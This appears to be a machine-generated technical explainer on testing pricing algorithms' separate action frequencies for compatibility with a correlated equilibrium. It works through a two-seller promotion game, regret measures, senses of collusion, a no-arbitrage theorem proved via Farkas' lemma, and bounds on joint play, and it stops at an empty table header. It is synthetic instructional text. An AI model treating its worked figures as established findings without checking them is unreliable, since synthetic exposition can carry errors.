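# Testing pricing algorithms for correlated equilibrium from action frequencies, and what the result says about collusion

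## Pricing agents, action frequencies and equilibrium concepts

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets or recommends a firm's prices. Firms in travel, entertainment, retail and platform services increasingly use such programs, according to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025). Some follow rules that a person wrote. Others, known as pricing agents, try out prices, record the profit and move towards the prices that have earned the most. Competition authorities, which enforce the law against cartels, want to know whether these programs compete or keep prices high at customers' expense. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers benchmarks for the behaviour of self-interested sellers, which an authority can compare with the prices that sellers actually charged.

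What an authority can infer about competition depends on its records. Suppose two online shops sell the same coffee machine, and in each shop a program chooses every Monday between the regular price and a promotion. The authority's data show that over a year each shop charged the regular price in 26 weeks and ran a promotion in the other 26, but not which weeks these were. The authority wants to determine from these data whether the two shops compete.

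### Separate and joint frequencies

The programs themselves work from much richer data. The OECD lists prices, volumes, inventory and customer responsiveness among the usual inputs. The economist Joseph Harrington, in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019), imagines a program for a bookseller that uses both firms' past prices, its owner's past sales, the cost of each product and the time of year. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulates agents with less data, which observe only market prices and their own profits. A full log of such a program would have one line per decision, with the date, the price, the resulting sales or profit and often the rival's price. Anyone with that log could compare the two shops' prices week by week. The authority in the example has only the number of weeks at each price, without the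 dates.

Those counts, written as shares, are the *separate frequencies* (statisticians call them marginals): how often each seller charged each price, seller by seller. The *joint frequencies* are the shares of weeks in which each combination of prices occurred. Write q(a, r) for the share of weeks in which seller i charged price a while its rivals charged r. Seller i's separate frequency for price a is then the sum over everything the rivals might have been doing:

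pᵢ(a) = Σᵣ q(a, r)

Joint frequencies therefore determine the separate ones, but the separate frequencies don't determine the joint ones. If the two shops take turns, so that exactly one is on promotion each week, each is on promotion half the time. The same is true if both charge the regular price one week and both run a promotion the next.

An authority might have only the separate action frequencies of each firm. *In Search of Lost Correlation* (Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick, 2026) gives the example of government-regulated procurement auctions, where an analyst may have each firm's history of bids while the joint history stays confidential. The paper's theorem provides the exact condition, a kind of no-arbitrage condition, under which separate frequencies could have come from a correlated equilibrium of a known game.

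### The promotion game

The *stage game* is the one-period pricing game that the sellers play repeatedly. It consists of the players, their possible prices and their profits. In the *promotion game*, two sellers each choose between holding their regular price H and running a promotion L. In each cell, the first number is the first seller's profit and the second is the second seller's.

| | Second seller: H | Second seller: L |
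|---|---|---|
| **First seller: H** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **First seller: L** | 7, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one reading of these numbers, a seller that promotes alone draws customers from its rival and earns slightly more than if both held the regular price. If both promote at once, they attract hardly any new customers and give away their margin. A seller whose rival is already on promotion earns more by keeping its regular price that week and serving its few loyal customers.

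A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of independent choices from which no seller gains by deviating alone. If the second seller chooses H, the first earns 7 from a promotion and 6 from the regular price, so it should promote. If the second chooses L, the first earns 0 from a promotion and 1 from the regular price, so it should keep the regular price. The second seller faces the same payoffs. HL (first seller at H, second at L) and LH are therefore both Nash equilibria, while HH and LL are not.

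There is also an equilibrium in which both sellers randomise. If the rival charges H with probability x, holding H earns 6x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 5x on average, and promoting earns 7x. A seller will mix the two prices only if they earn the same on average, which happens at x = 1/2. So each seller charges H half the time, independently of the other, and earns 3.5 on average.

The game is stylised. Real sellers have more than two prices and rarely know their demand this well. In the usual textbook models, a seller's best response to a lower rival price is also to lower its own, whereas here it is to charge the higher price. But the arithmetic is simple, and the sellers have a reason to coordinate. The game is nearly the same as the game of "chicken" that the game theorist Robert Aumann used as an illustration in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), where the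 payoffs are 6,6; 2,7; 7,2; and 0,0.

The *competitive price* is the price in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and a *supra-competitive price* is one above it. In the promotion game, H is not supra-competitive on its own, because one seller charges it in the Nash equilibrium HL and the other charges it in LH. But no Nash equilibrium has both sellers charging H every week. That would earn them 12 together, compared with 8 in HL or LH and 7 in the mixed equilibrium.

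### Three equilibrium concepts

With uᵢ(a, r) for seller i's profit, the Nash condition is that for every price a that seller i uses, and every alternative b,

Σᵣ p₋ᵢ(r) · [uᵢ(a, r) − uᵢ(b, r)] ≥ 0

Here p₋ᵢ(r) is the probability that the rivals set prices r. Everyone chooses independently, so this probability is the product of the rivals' separate frequencies. This is why separate frequencies are enough to test for Nash equilibrium directly, as Chambers and colleagues point out. If the promotion game describes the profits of the two coffee-machine shops, their half-and-half frequencies pass the test because they match those of the mixed equilibrium.

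But nothing guarantees that the shops choose independently. Both programs see the same calendar and, quite possibly, each other's prices. Correlated equilibrium allows for this. In Aumann's telling, chance draws a combination of actions and then suggests to each player its own part of the draw, and nothing more. (Later authors give the job to a mediator.) The players know the odds of the draw but not what the others heard. A *correlated equilibrium* is a joint distribution of actions in which each seller, knowing only its own assigned action, cannot gain by switching to another, provided the others do as suggested. For every seller i, every price a and every alternative b,

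Σᵣ q(a, r) · [uᵢ(a, r) − uᵢ(b, r)] ≥ 0

The correlated equilibrium condition differs from the Nash condition only in its weights. Dividing q(a, r) by pᵢ(a) gives the probability that the rivals heard r, given that seller i heard a, so a seller can sometimes infer from its own suggestion what the rivals are likely to do.

Suppose the sellers in the promotion game take turns, playing HL half the time and LH half the time. A mediator could arrange this by tossing a coin and telling each seller what to play. A seller told to play H knows that its rival was told to play L, so it earns 1 by following the suggestion and 0 by switching. A seller told to play L knows that its rival was told to play H, so it earns 7 by following and 6 by switching. Neither seller gains by disobeying, so taking turns is a correlated equilibrium, and each seller averages 4. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because that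 would require the sellers to choose independently.

A joint distribution satisfies all four conditions for this game, and so is a correlated equilibrium, exactly when HL and LH each occur at least as often as HH and at least as often as LL. For example, when the first seller is told H, obeying loses it 1 if the rival was also told H and gains it 1 if the rival was told L, so q(HL) must be at least q(HH). The shops whose prices always match break this rule because they never produce HL or LH.

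Taking turns alternates between two Nash equilibria, and Aumann notes that any such mixture is a correlated equilibrium. Private suggestions can earn both players more. In Aumann's version of the game, a random draw selects HH, HL or LH with probability one third each, and each player hears only its own action. A player that hears L knows the other heard H, and has no reason to switch. A player that hears H thinks it equally likely that the other heard H or L. Obeying then earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, while switching earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both players therefore obey, and each averages 5, which no mixture of the game's Nash equilibria can give to both.

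A correlated equilibrium in price data does not by itself mean that anybody sent instructions, because the concept does not require an actual mediator. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review written for the fiftieth anniversary of Aumann's first article on the subject, point out that no mediator explicitly appears in that article. The players observe events outside the game, and what one observes may be related to what another does. Learning programs' choices can also become correlated through their shared past. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, call the common history that all players observe "a natural coordination device".

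The authority's question is then whether the separate frequencies are *compatible*, meaning that at least one correlated equilibrium of the stage game would produce them. Half and half is compatible in the promotion game because taking turns produces it.

*Coarse correlated equilibrium* is a weaker condition: no seller gains by replacing all its actions with one fixed action. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, puts the difference in terms of timing. The seller compares always following the suggestions with committing to a single price before it hears any of them. For every seller i and every fixed price b,

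Σₐ Σᵣ q(a, r) · [uᵢ(a, r) − uᵢ(b, r)] ≥ 0

A seller can satisfy this on average and still choose badly whenever it sets one particular price. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. The players play scissors against paper half the time and paper against scissors the other half, so each averages 0. Whenever a player holds paper, its opponent holds scissors, and switching to rock would turn a loss into a win, so this is not a correlated equilibrium. A player that always chose rock would also average 0, while one that always chose paper or always chose scissors would sometimes tie and would average −3.5 or −2.5, respectively. No single fixed action beats what the players already get, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

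The two concepts coincide in the promotion game because each seller has only two prices. If a seller commits to H, its price changes only in the weeks when it would have charged L, so committing to H is the same deviation as switching from L to H. Forges and Ray note that the concepts coincide whenever every player has just two actions, so they can differ only if some seller has at least three prices.

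### Regret

The definitions so far describe distributions. An auditor with a dated record can get at the same conditions by asking how much money a seller left on the table. Number the periods t = 1 to T, and let aₜ be the seller's price and rₜ its rivals' prices in period t. *External regret*, or best-in-hindsight regret, is the average profit a seller could have added by charging the best single price throughout:

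max over b of (1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(b, rₜ) − uᵢ(aₜ, rₜ)]

*Swap regret*, which some authors call calibrated regret, is the average profit a seller could have added by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one. A replacement rule f assigns to every price a substitute, possibly the same price again:

max over f of (1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(f(aₜ), rₜ) − uᵢ(aₜ, rₜ)]

The two shops that move in step each average 3. In the weeks at H, a promotion would have earned 7 instead of 6, and in the weeks at L, the regular price would have earned 1 instead of 0. Switching to the other price every week would therefore have added 1 per week, so swap regret is 1. Holding either price all year would have averaged 3.5, so external regret is 0.5. Shops that take turns average 4, and they have no regret of either kind, because any constant price would have averaged 3.5 and no swap would have earned them more.

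Both measures hold rivals' prices at their observed values, so they don't account for the possibility that a rival might retaliate in April against a promotion in March.

Hartline states that, for any finite record, no seller has swap regret if and only if the joint frequencies form a correlated equilibrium, and no seller has external regret if and only if they form a coarse correlated equilibrium. The proof groups the periods by the prices that occurred in them, which turns the average over time into a sum weighted by joint frequencies and the regret conditions into the equilibrium conditions above. Hart and Mas-Colell prove a version for play that goes on indefinitely, in which the regrets vanish exactly when the joint frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria. These equivalences do not establish whether a given pricing agent's regret will vanish. Hartline also proposes calling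 a seller's behaviour competitive when its swap regret vanishes. Under that definition, a seller can ensure that it is competing whatever its rivals do.

### What "collusion" can mean

"Collusion" has a less settled meaning than "competition". Writers on pricing algorithms use it in at least three senses.

In its loosest sense, collusion just means that sellers charge supra-competitive prices, however they came to do so. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) uses "spurious collusion" for what happens among stateless algorithms, which do not condition their prices on what the rival has charged. Harrington would not call high prices alone collusion, and gives the example of firms that lobby the government for a price floor, where regulation keeps prices high.

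Harrington himself defines collusion as sellers following strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. In the promotion game, both sellers might charge H as long as neither has ever deviated. If the second seller runs a promotion, the first promotes every week from then on and the second goes back to H. The deviation earns the second seller 7 instead of 6 once, and then 1 a week instead of 6. The threat must also be credible, meaning that the punisher gains by carrying it out when the time comes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) treats this requirement as part of the precise meaning of collusion. The threat is credible here because LH is a Nash equilibrium and gives the punisher 7. A scheme like this can make HH in every week an equilibrium of the repeated game, even though it is not a correlated equilibrium of the stage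 game. As long as nobody deviates, the price record contains no punishment.

Lawyers usually use "collusion" to mean an agreement. American and European law prohibit agreements between competitors to restrict competition, and Harrington reports that successful cases have almost always included evidence of an overt act of communication. If two firms' pricing programs learned to reward and punish each other without the firms ever communicating, the programs would be colluding in the economist's sense, but on Harrington's reading this would be legal. Sethi (2026) disagrees, arguing in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that American antitrust law already covers such programs.

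## The no-arbitrage test on separate action frequencies

Before an authority can argue about collusion in any of these senses, it needs to know whether its data fit any correlated equilibrium. For the two coffee-machine shops, taking turns was a correlated equilibrium that fit their half-and-half frequencies. Now suppose each shop held the regular price in 90% of the weeks. Taking turns no longer fits, but some other correlated equilibrium might. An analyst who tries a dozen joint distributions without success still hasn't shown that none fits.

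A theorem that Chambers and colleagues released in March 2026 lets the analyst rule out all of them at once. It shows that no correlated equilibrium fits the frequencies if and only if an outsider who knows only the game and the separate frequencies could expect to make money from the sellers through some scheme of advice and fees. Economists call a condition of this kind "no arbitrage" because traders call a riskless profit an arbitrage.

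### The test as a linear program

The analyst starts with the separate frequencies pᵢ(a) and every seller's profits uᵢ, in a game with finitely many sellers and prices. Chambers and colleagues treat both as exactly known, and they offer no statistical procedure for frequencies that come from a limited sample of weeks. The unknown is the joint distribution q. It has to satisfy:

q(a, r) ≥ 0, for every combination of prices

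Σᵣ q(a, r) = pᵢ(a), for every seller i and price a

Σᵣ q(a, r) · [uᵢ(a, r) − uᵢ(b, r)] ≥ 0, for every seller i, price a and alternative b

The second line requires the joint distribution to fit the data, and the third is the definition of correlated equilibrium. Every line is linear in q, so ordinary linear-programming software can decide whether a solution exists. Two sellers with ten prices each give 100 unknowns, 20 equalities and 180 incentive constraints. Five such sellers give 100,000 unknowns, but only 50 equalities and 450 incentive constraints.

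Doval and Eilat (2023), in *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion*, had already defined a more general version of this question, in which the players are also uncertain about some state of the world. If there is only one possible state, it reduces to the question that Chambers and colleagues answer. Doval and Eilat describe such problems as constrained optimal transport. Optimal transport deals with joint distributions that have given marginals. At least one always exists, because the players could be choosing independently, but there may be none that satisfies the incentive constraints. Doval and Eilat solved the general problem for a single decision maker. For several players with one action distribution each, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024), in *Revealed Information*, solve it in "ring networks", where the first player cares only about its own action and the state, and each later player cares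 only about its own action and the previous player's. Competing sellers don't form such a chain, because each one's profit depends on the other's price.

The promotion game is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose both shops charge H in a share s of the weeks, and let x be the unknown share of weeks in which both charge H together. Then HL and LH each have share s − x, and LL has the remaining 1 − 2s + x. In a correlated equilibrium of this game, HL and LH must each occur at least as often as HH and at least as often as LL. So

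s − x ≥ x, which means x ≤ s/2

s − x ≥ 1 − 2s + x, which means x ≤ (3s − 1)/2

No share can be negative, so x must also be at least 0 and at least 2s − 1. A suitable x exists when neither lower bound exceeds either upper bound. Comparing 0 with (3s − 1)/2 gives s ≥ 1/3, and comparing 2s − 1 with s/2 gives s ≤ 2/3. The other two comparisons hold for every s between 0 and 1. Equal frequencies are therefore compatible exactly when s lies between 1/3 and 2/3, or when each shop held the regular price in 18 to 34 weeks of a 52-week year.

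The upper limit exists because a shop told to charge H will obey only if its rival is on promotion in at least half of those weeks, which is impossible if both shops rarely run promotions. If each charges H 90% of the time, both charge H in at least 80% of all weeks, so a shop charges H while its rival is on promotion in at most 10% of all weeks. At s = 2/3, the rival can be on promotion in at most half of the weeks when a shop charges H, which just meets the condition. The only correlated equilibrium with these frequencies is Aumann's distribution, with HH, HL and LH at one third each. At s = 1/3, the only one has HL, LH and LL at one third each.

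If the first shop charges H with frequency s₁ and the second with frequency s₂, removing x in the same way leaves

1 ≤ 2s₁ + s₂ ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ s₁ + 2s₂ ≤ 2

So a shop that charges the regular price 90% of the time can still pass if its rival charges it between 5% and 20% of the time. This method of removing an unknown by comparing its lower bounds with its upper bounds is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination. It works for any finite game, so the compatible frequencies always form a region with finitely many straight edges or flat faces. It is a poor method for large games because the number of inequalities grows at each step, as Ball (2023) notes in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*.

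### Advice, fees and transfers

The observer in the theorem offers each seller a contract that depends on the price the mediator has suggested to it. Her recommendation ηᵢ(a, b) is the probability with which seller i should charge b when the mediator has suggested a. Her fee fᵢ(a) is what the seller pays her when the suggestion was a, and a negative fee is a payment from her to the seller. If the rivals charge r, the seller's average gain from taking the advice, before the fee, is

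Gᵢ(a, r) = [Σ over b of ηᵢ(a, b) · uᵢ(b, r)] − uᵢ(a, r)

A cautious seller on its own would sign only if the fee never exceeded the gain, whatever the rivals charged. The observer could then make money only from a seller that sometimes uses a strictly dominated price, which is one that always earns less than some other price or mixture of prices, no matter what the rivals do. Neither price in the promotion game is strictly dominated, so even shops that never ran a promotion would pass.

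Chambers and colleagues give the observer more scope by letting the sellers insure one another. Before play, the sellers agree on transfers among themselves for every combination of prices, and in each combination the transfers sum to zero. Then it no longer matters if one seller would lose from the deal in some combination, as long as the group does not. Writing aᵢ for seller i's price and rᵢ for the prices of its rivals, the requirement is that in every combination

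f₁(a₁) + … + fₙ(aₙ) ≤ G₁(a₁, r₁) + … + Gₙ(aₙ, rₙ)

The observer's expected profit is the sum of her fees, weighted by the separate frequencies:

Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) · fᵢ(a)

The frequencies are *unexploitable by action-wise transfer schemes* if no recommendations and fees that meet the requirement give her a positive expected profit. The theorem is that separate frequencies are compatible with a correlated equilibrium if and only if they are unexploitable in this sense.

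For the shops that each charge H 90% of the time, the observer can advise a seller that hears H to switch to L and give no advice to a seller that hears L. Her fee is 1 on H and −2 on L.

| Suggested prices | First seller's gain | Second seller's gain | Total gain | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| HL | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| LH | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 | −2 + 1 = −1 |
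| LL | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 − 2 = −4 |

The fees do not exceed the gain in any row, so the scheme is admissible. In row HL, the first seller loses 1 by switching and pays a fee of 1, while the second receives 2 from the observer. A transfer of 2 from the second seller to the first lets both break even.

Each seller pays the observer 1 with frequency s and receives 2 from her with frequency 1 − s, which comes to 3s − 2 on average. Her expected profit from the two together is

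2(3s − 2)

This is positive for every s above 2/3. At s = 0.9 it is 1.4 a week, and if the shops never ran a promotion it would be 2.

For shops that promote too often, she reverses the scheme. A seller that hears L should switch to H, and the fees are 1 on L and −2 on H. At LL, each seller would earn 1 instead of 0 by switching alone, so the total gain is 2 and the fees also total 2. At HL, the second seller would earn 6 instead of 7 by switching to H, so the total gain and the total fees are both −1. The same is true at LH. At HH, nobody switches and the observer pays out 4. Her expected profit is 2(1 − 3s), which is positive for every s below 1/3.

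At HH, each seller gains 1 if it switches alone, but if both took the advice they would end up at LL and earn nothing. The table adds the two gains because correlated equilibrium is a condition on one seller deviating at a time. The contract is easier to picture as a side bet on what each seller could have earned by deviating alone than as advice that everyone will act on.

### Where the fees come from

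The proof rests on Farkas' lemma, a result about systems of linear equations and inequalities. Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, presents it in the form that the Hungarian mathematician Julius Farkas proved in 1902. Given matrices A and B and vectors c and d, exactly one of the following holds. Either some vector x satisfies

Ax = c, Bx ≤ d, x ≥ 0

or some multipliers y and z satisfy

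yA + zB ≥ 0, z ≥ 0, y·c + z·d < 0

The two can't both hold. If they did, we could multiply each condition on x by its multiplier and add the results. The left-hand side would then be a sum of non-negative coefficients times non-negative unknowns, yet it would have to be no larger than a negative number. The substantive part of the lemma is the converse, that an unsolvable system always has multipliers that produce this contradiction.

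In the frequency test, x is the list of joint frequencies q. The equalities Ax = c say that q fits the data, so c is the list of separate frequencies. The inequalities Bx ≤ d are the incentive constraints with their signs turned round, so that no seller's average gain from replacing a with b exceeds zero, and d consists of zeros. Every equality gets a multiplier yᵢ(a) and every incentive constraint gets a multiplier zᵢ(a, b). Since there is one unknown for each combination of prices, the condition yA + zB ≥ 0 also becomes one inequality for each combination:

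Σᵢ yᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ [Σ over b of zᵢ(aᵢ, b) · (uᵢ(b, rᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, rᵢ))] ≥ 0

The last condition of the lemma becomes Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) · yᵢ(a) < 0. We call −yᵢ(a) the fee fᵢ(a) and zᵢ(a, b) the recommendation ηᵢ(a, b). The earlier inequality then means that total fees are no larger than total gains in every combination, and the last condition means that the observer's expected profit is positive.

The multipliers z need not be probabilities, because for a given a they may add up to more than 1. Dividing the multipliers and all the fees by the same large enough number brings each sum down to at most 1 without changing the sign of the profit. Any probability left over goes to the advice "keep your price", which brings neither gain nor loss.

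The fee on a price is thus the multiplier on the requirement that the price occur as often as in the data. The recommendation to replace a with b is the multiplier on the requirement that seller i not gain by doing so. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, mention that the game theorist Roger Myerson had called the multipliers on these incentive constraints "shadow prices". Fees can be negative but recommendations can't, because multiplying by a negative number preserves an equality but reverses an inequality. Ball makes the more general point that the more restrictive a condition is, the easier it is to contradict and the fewer limits there are on its multiplier.

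Either verdict is easy to check. An auditor can confirm a pass with just one joint distribution that satisfies the constraints. Confirming a failure requires the fees and recommendations, which the auditor can check one combination at a time, as in the table above. Ball's proof uses only ordinary arithmetic and still holds when every number is a fraction, so if the profits and frequencies are fractions, a failure can be proved in fractions too, without rounding.

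The incentive constraints compare each seller's own profits at different prices, not profits across sellers. If the authority measured the first shop's profits in dollars and the second's in euros, the fees would change but the verdict would not. The verdict does depend on measuring each seller's profit differences correctly.

### Why the scheme must work for every joint distribution

The observer doesn't know which prices occur together, but her expected profit doesn't depend on it. Suppose the two shops at s = 0.9 always match, with HH in 90% of weeks and LL in 10%. She collects 2 in each HH week and pays 4 in each LL week, so she averages 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. If the shops never promote at the same time, HH occurs in 80% of weeks and HL and LH in 10% each. She pays 1 in each HL or LH week, so she again averages 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. Each fee depends on only one seller's price, so the average fee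 depends only on the separate frequencies.

The sellers' gains, however, depend on which prices they charge together, so the fees must not exceed the gains for any combination of prices. The fees then can't exceed the gains on average either, whatever the joint distribution. The easy half of the theorem follows. In a correlated equilibrium, no seller gains on average by replacing one price with another, so the total expected gain from any advice is at most zero. The expected fees can't exceed that gain, so the observer can't expect a profit. A profitable scheme therefore rules out every correlated equilibrium with those frequencies.

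An observer who knew the joint frequencies could often do better. If the shops always match and charge H half the time, she could advise both to switch every week. This would gain them 2 in total at either HH or LL, so she could charge 2 a week. If she knows only the separate frequencies, she must allow for the shops taking turns. At HL and LH the same advice loses the sellers 2 in total, so the fees must sum to −2 or less in each case. With half-and-half frequencies, the expected total fee is the average of the totals at HL and LH, so she would expect to lose at least 2 a week. No other advice would make her a profit either, because half-and-half frequencies are compatible.

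By linear-programming duality, the most she can expect to earn equals the smallest total swap regret that the sellers could have under any joint distribution that fits the data. At s = 0.9, regret is smallest if the shops never promote in the same week. A shop that replaced H with L would then gain 1 in the 80% of weeks when both are at H, and lose 1 in the 10% when only its rival is on promotion. Each shop therefore has a swap regret of 0.7, for a total of 1.4. So the authority can conclude, without knowing which weeks either shop promoted, that the two gave up at least 1.4 a week between them by this measure. If they never promoted in the same week, they would be earning 11.2 a week between them.

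Chambers and colleagues also prove a version for Nash equilibrium, which shows what the observer loses by not knowing the joint frequencies. In a Nash equilibrium the sellers choose independently, so their separate frequencies determine the joint ones. The observer may set a different fee for each combination of prices, and she needs a positive expected profit only under that joint distribution. The separate frequencies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if no such scheme is profitable. In terms of Farkas' lemma, the data now fix every joint frequency, so there is one equality, and hence one fee, for each combination.

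Suppose both shops charge H 60% of the time. If they choose independently, HH occurs in 36% of weeks, HL and LH in 24% each, and LL in 16%. The observer again advises switching from H to L, and sets the total fee equal to the shops' total gain in every combination, which is 2 at HH, −1 at HL and LH, and 0 at LL. She earns 0.72 − 0.48 = 0.24 a week, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. If each shop's fee can depend only on its own price, she can't make a profit, because some correlated equilibrium has these frequencies, such as one with HH, HL and LH in 30% of weeks each and LL in 10%. When both shops charge H with the same frequency s, only s = 1/2 passes the Nash test, while any s from 1/3 to 2/3 passes the correlated equilibrium test. Chambers and colleagues suggest that a record that fails the Nash test but passes the correlated equilibrium test may point to collusion.

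### Dominated actions and miscoordination

The paper's own examples use a game in which the two players always receive the same payoff. The first chooses between T and B, and the second among L, M and R. (L here has nothing to do with promotions.)

If they choose T and L, each player earns 9. If they choose B and M, each earns 1. The other four combinations earn them nothing.

The second player always earns zero from R. Replacing R with L or M at equal odds would gain the player 4.5 on average against T and 0.5 against B. (The paper's table gives 0.5 in both places, which doesn't affect the argument.) The observer can recommend this replacement, charging a fee of 0.5 on R and nothing on the other actions. She then profits if R has any positive frequency. This scheme needs no transfers because R is strictly dominated.

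In the second example nobody uses a dominated action, but the two players' frequencies cannot occur together in a correlated equilibrium. The first player chooses T and B half the time each. The second chooses L a quarter of the time and M three quarters of the time. Chambers and colleagues remark that M seems too frequent, and counting confirms it. When the second player is told to play M, switching to L would gain it 9 if the first plays T and lose it 1 if the first plays B. It will obey only if M coincides with B at least nine times as often as with T. But because T is played in half of all periods and M in three quarters, they must coincide in at least a quarter of periods. M and B can coincide in at most half, which is at most twice as often as M and T.

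The observer advises the second player to replace M with L. She charges it 9 for M and pays the first player 10 for B, with no other fees. At TM the switch gains 9 and the fee is 9. At BM the switch loses 1 and the fees come to 9 − 10 = −1. Nobody switches in the remaining four combinations, where the fees are 0 under T and −10 under B. The scheme is therefore admissible, and her expected profit is

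¾ · 9 − ½ · 10 = 7/4

The first player receives no advice. Its payment for B covers the periods in which the second player's switch goes wrong, and the observer can afford it because she knows that B occurs only half the time. If T and B each occur half the time, M can occur in up to 5/9 of periods in a correlated equilibrium. At that maximum, BM occurs in 1/2 of all periods, TM in 1/18 and TL in the remaining 4/9.

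### Joint coherence

Chambers and colleagues consider Nau and McCardle's 1990 paper the closest to their own work. Nau and McCardle also have an outside observer who tries to make money from the players, but their observer knows nothing about the action frequencies.

Nau and McCardle took the idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who called a person's betting odds coherent if no opponent could combine bets at those odds into a guaranteed win. They extended it to games by treating every choice as a willingness to bet. A seller that charges H when it could have charged L presumably expects H to earn at least as much. It should then accept a small bet that pays it the profit from H minus the profit from L, at whatever price the rival charges. The observer fixes the size of each bet in advance and, in Nau and McCardle's description, leaves the sizes with the players in sealed envelopes,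 one for each action, to open after they have chosen. A combination of actions is *jointly coherent* if no set of these bets would win the observer money in that combination without losing her money in some other.

Their main result is that a combination is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. The proof again uses a variant of Farkas' lemma. In one of their examples, from the economist Douglas Bernheim, each player has three actions, and the only jointly coherent combination has both choosing the middle one. The observer can find bets that win her 3 when both players avoid the middle action and 1 when exactly one of them does. Separate frequencies would fail the 2026 test in that game if either player ever chose another action.

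The test relies on bets that nobody has offered the players, which may seem strange. In *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, Nau and McCardle (1991) concede that the market for such bets usually doesn't exist, but reply that if players couldn't even imagine it, they could hardly have the precise common knowledge of each other's payoffs that game theory usually assumes. They add that if the players intend to play one of several Nash equilibria and haven't revealed which, the correlation may exist only from the observer's point of view. The frequency test doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the bets plausible, since the linear program gives the same result without an observer.

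Joint coherence doesn't rule out any pair of prices in the promotion game. A bet that wins the observer money at HH, because one seller would have done better to promote, loses her money when that seller is at H and its rival is on promotion. Every other bet, alone or in combination, also loses money at some pair of prices. This agrees with the main result, because the mixed Nash equilibrium gives each of the four pairs a probability of one quarter. Chambers and colleagues' observer can accept losing money at HL and LH because she knows how rarely the sellers promote. At s = 0.9, every pair of prices the sellers could charge in a given week is jointly coherent, but no correlated equilibrium has both of them charging H that often.

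## What separate frequencies leave unknown about joint play

A failed test rules out every correlated equilibrium, but a pass shows only that some correlated equilibrium fits the frequencies. The sellers may have been playing a different one, or none at all.

### Three kinds of play behind the same counts

Each coffee-machine shop charged H in 26 weeks and L in the other 26, and these frequencies pass the test. The table shows three ways the year could have gone, with the number of weeks at each pair of prices.

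| | HH | HL | LH | LL | Weekly profit per shop | Correlated equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent choice** | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 3.5 | Yes |
| **Taking turns** | 0 | 26 | 26 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| **Always matching** | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 3 | No |

Shops that always match prices could each earn 1 more in any week by switching alone to the other price. They still pass the test, because each shop's own price frequencies are the same as when shops take turns.

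The OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026) lists both bid rotation, in which firms take turns winning contracts, and identical bids among the possible signs of collusion in public tenders. The equivalents in the promotion game are taking turns and always matching, and an investigator could not detect either from the yearly counts.

Some evidence suggests that real promotions look like the first row. Using data from grocery chains and scanner panels, *Game Theory and Empirical Generalizations Concerning Competitive Promotions* (1995) reports that promotions were independent across competitors in markets that included coffee, ketchup and detergents. It interprets the promotions as mixed strategies. Separate counts for each seller could not have revealed this independence, because it is a property of the joint frequencies.

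Pricing programs may well not set prices independently of one another. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) uses hourly data from five major online retailers and finds that the faster firms appear to use automated rules that depend on rivals' prices. An authority that assumed independence for such firms would be taking for granted what it most needs to test.

### Bounds on joint play and profit

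The counts do put some limits on joint play. Let a be the share of weeks in which both shops charge H. Each shop charges H half the time, so HL and LH each have share 1/2 − a, which leaves a for LL. The first shop's average profit is

6a + 1(1/2 − a) + 7(1/2 − a) + 0a = 4 − 2a

and the second shop's is the same. No share can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 1/2, and each shop earned between 3 and 4 a week.

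These limits are a case of the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) uses them for a similar problem, where the two unmatched quantities are the outcomes that would follow with and without some treatment. If the shops charge H with frequencies s₁ and s₂, the bounds are

max(s₁ + s₂ − 1, 0) ≤ share of HH ≤ min(s₁, s₂)

The shops reach the upper bound if their prices move together as much as the frequencies allow, and the lower bound if the prices move in opposite directions as much as possible. The bounds are sharp, so nothing narrower follows from the separate frequencies alone.

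Correlated equilibrium narrows the range because it requires HL and LH each to occur at least as often as HH and LL. This means 1/2 − a ≥ a, so a can be at most 1/4, and each shop earns between 3.5 and 4. Independent choice gives a = 1/4, which leaves each shop indifferent between the two prices. If the shops matched any more often, each would do better to switch prices.

The authority can use the narrower range only if it already has reason to believe that the shops are in a correlated equilibrium, and passing the test doesn't give it one. A pass means that the smallest total swap regret consistent with the data is zero, but the actual regret could be larger. Once a exceeds 1/4, each shop's swap regret is 4a − 1, which reaches 1 a week, or a third of what they earn, when the shops always match.

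How much the frequencies leave unknown about joint play depends on how often the shops vary their prices. If both shops charge H with the same frequency s, and x is the share of weeks in which both charge H, each shop earns 8s − 2x.

| Frequency of H at each shop | Share of HH that fits | Profit per shop | Share of HH in correlated equilibrium | Profit per shop in correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
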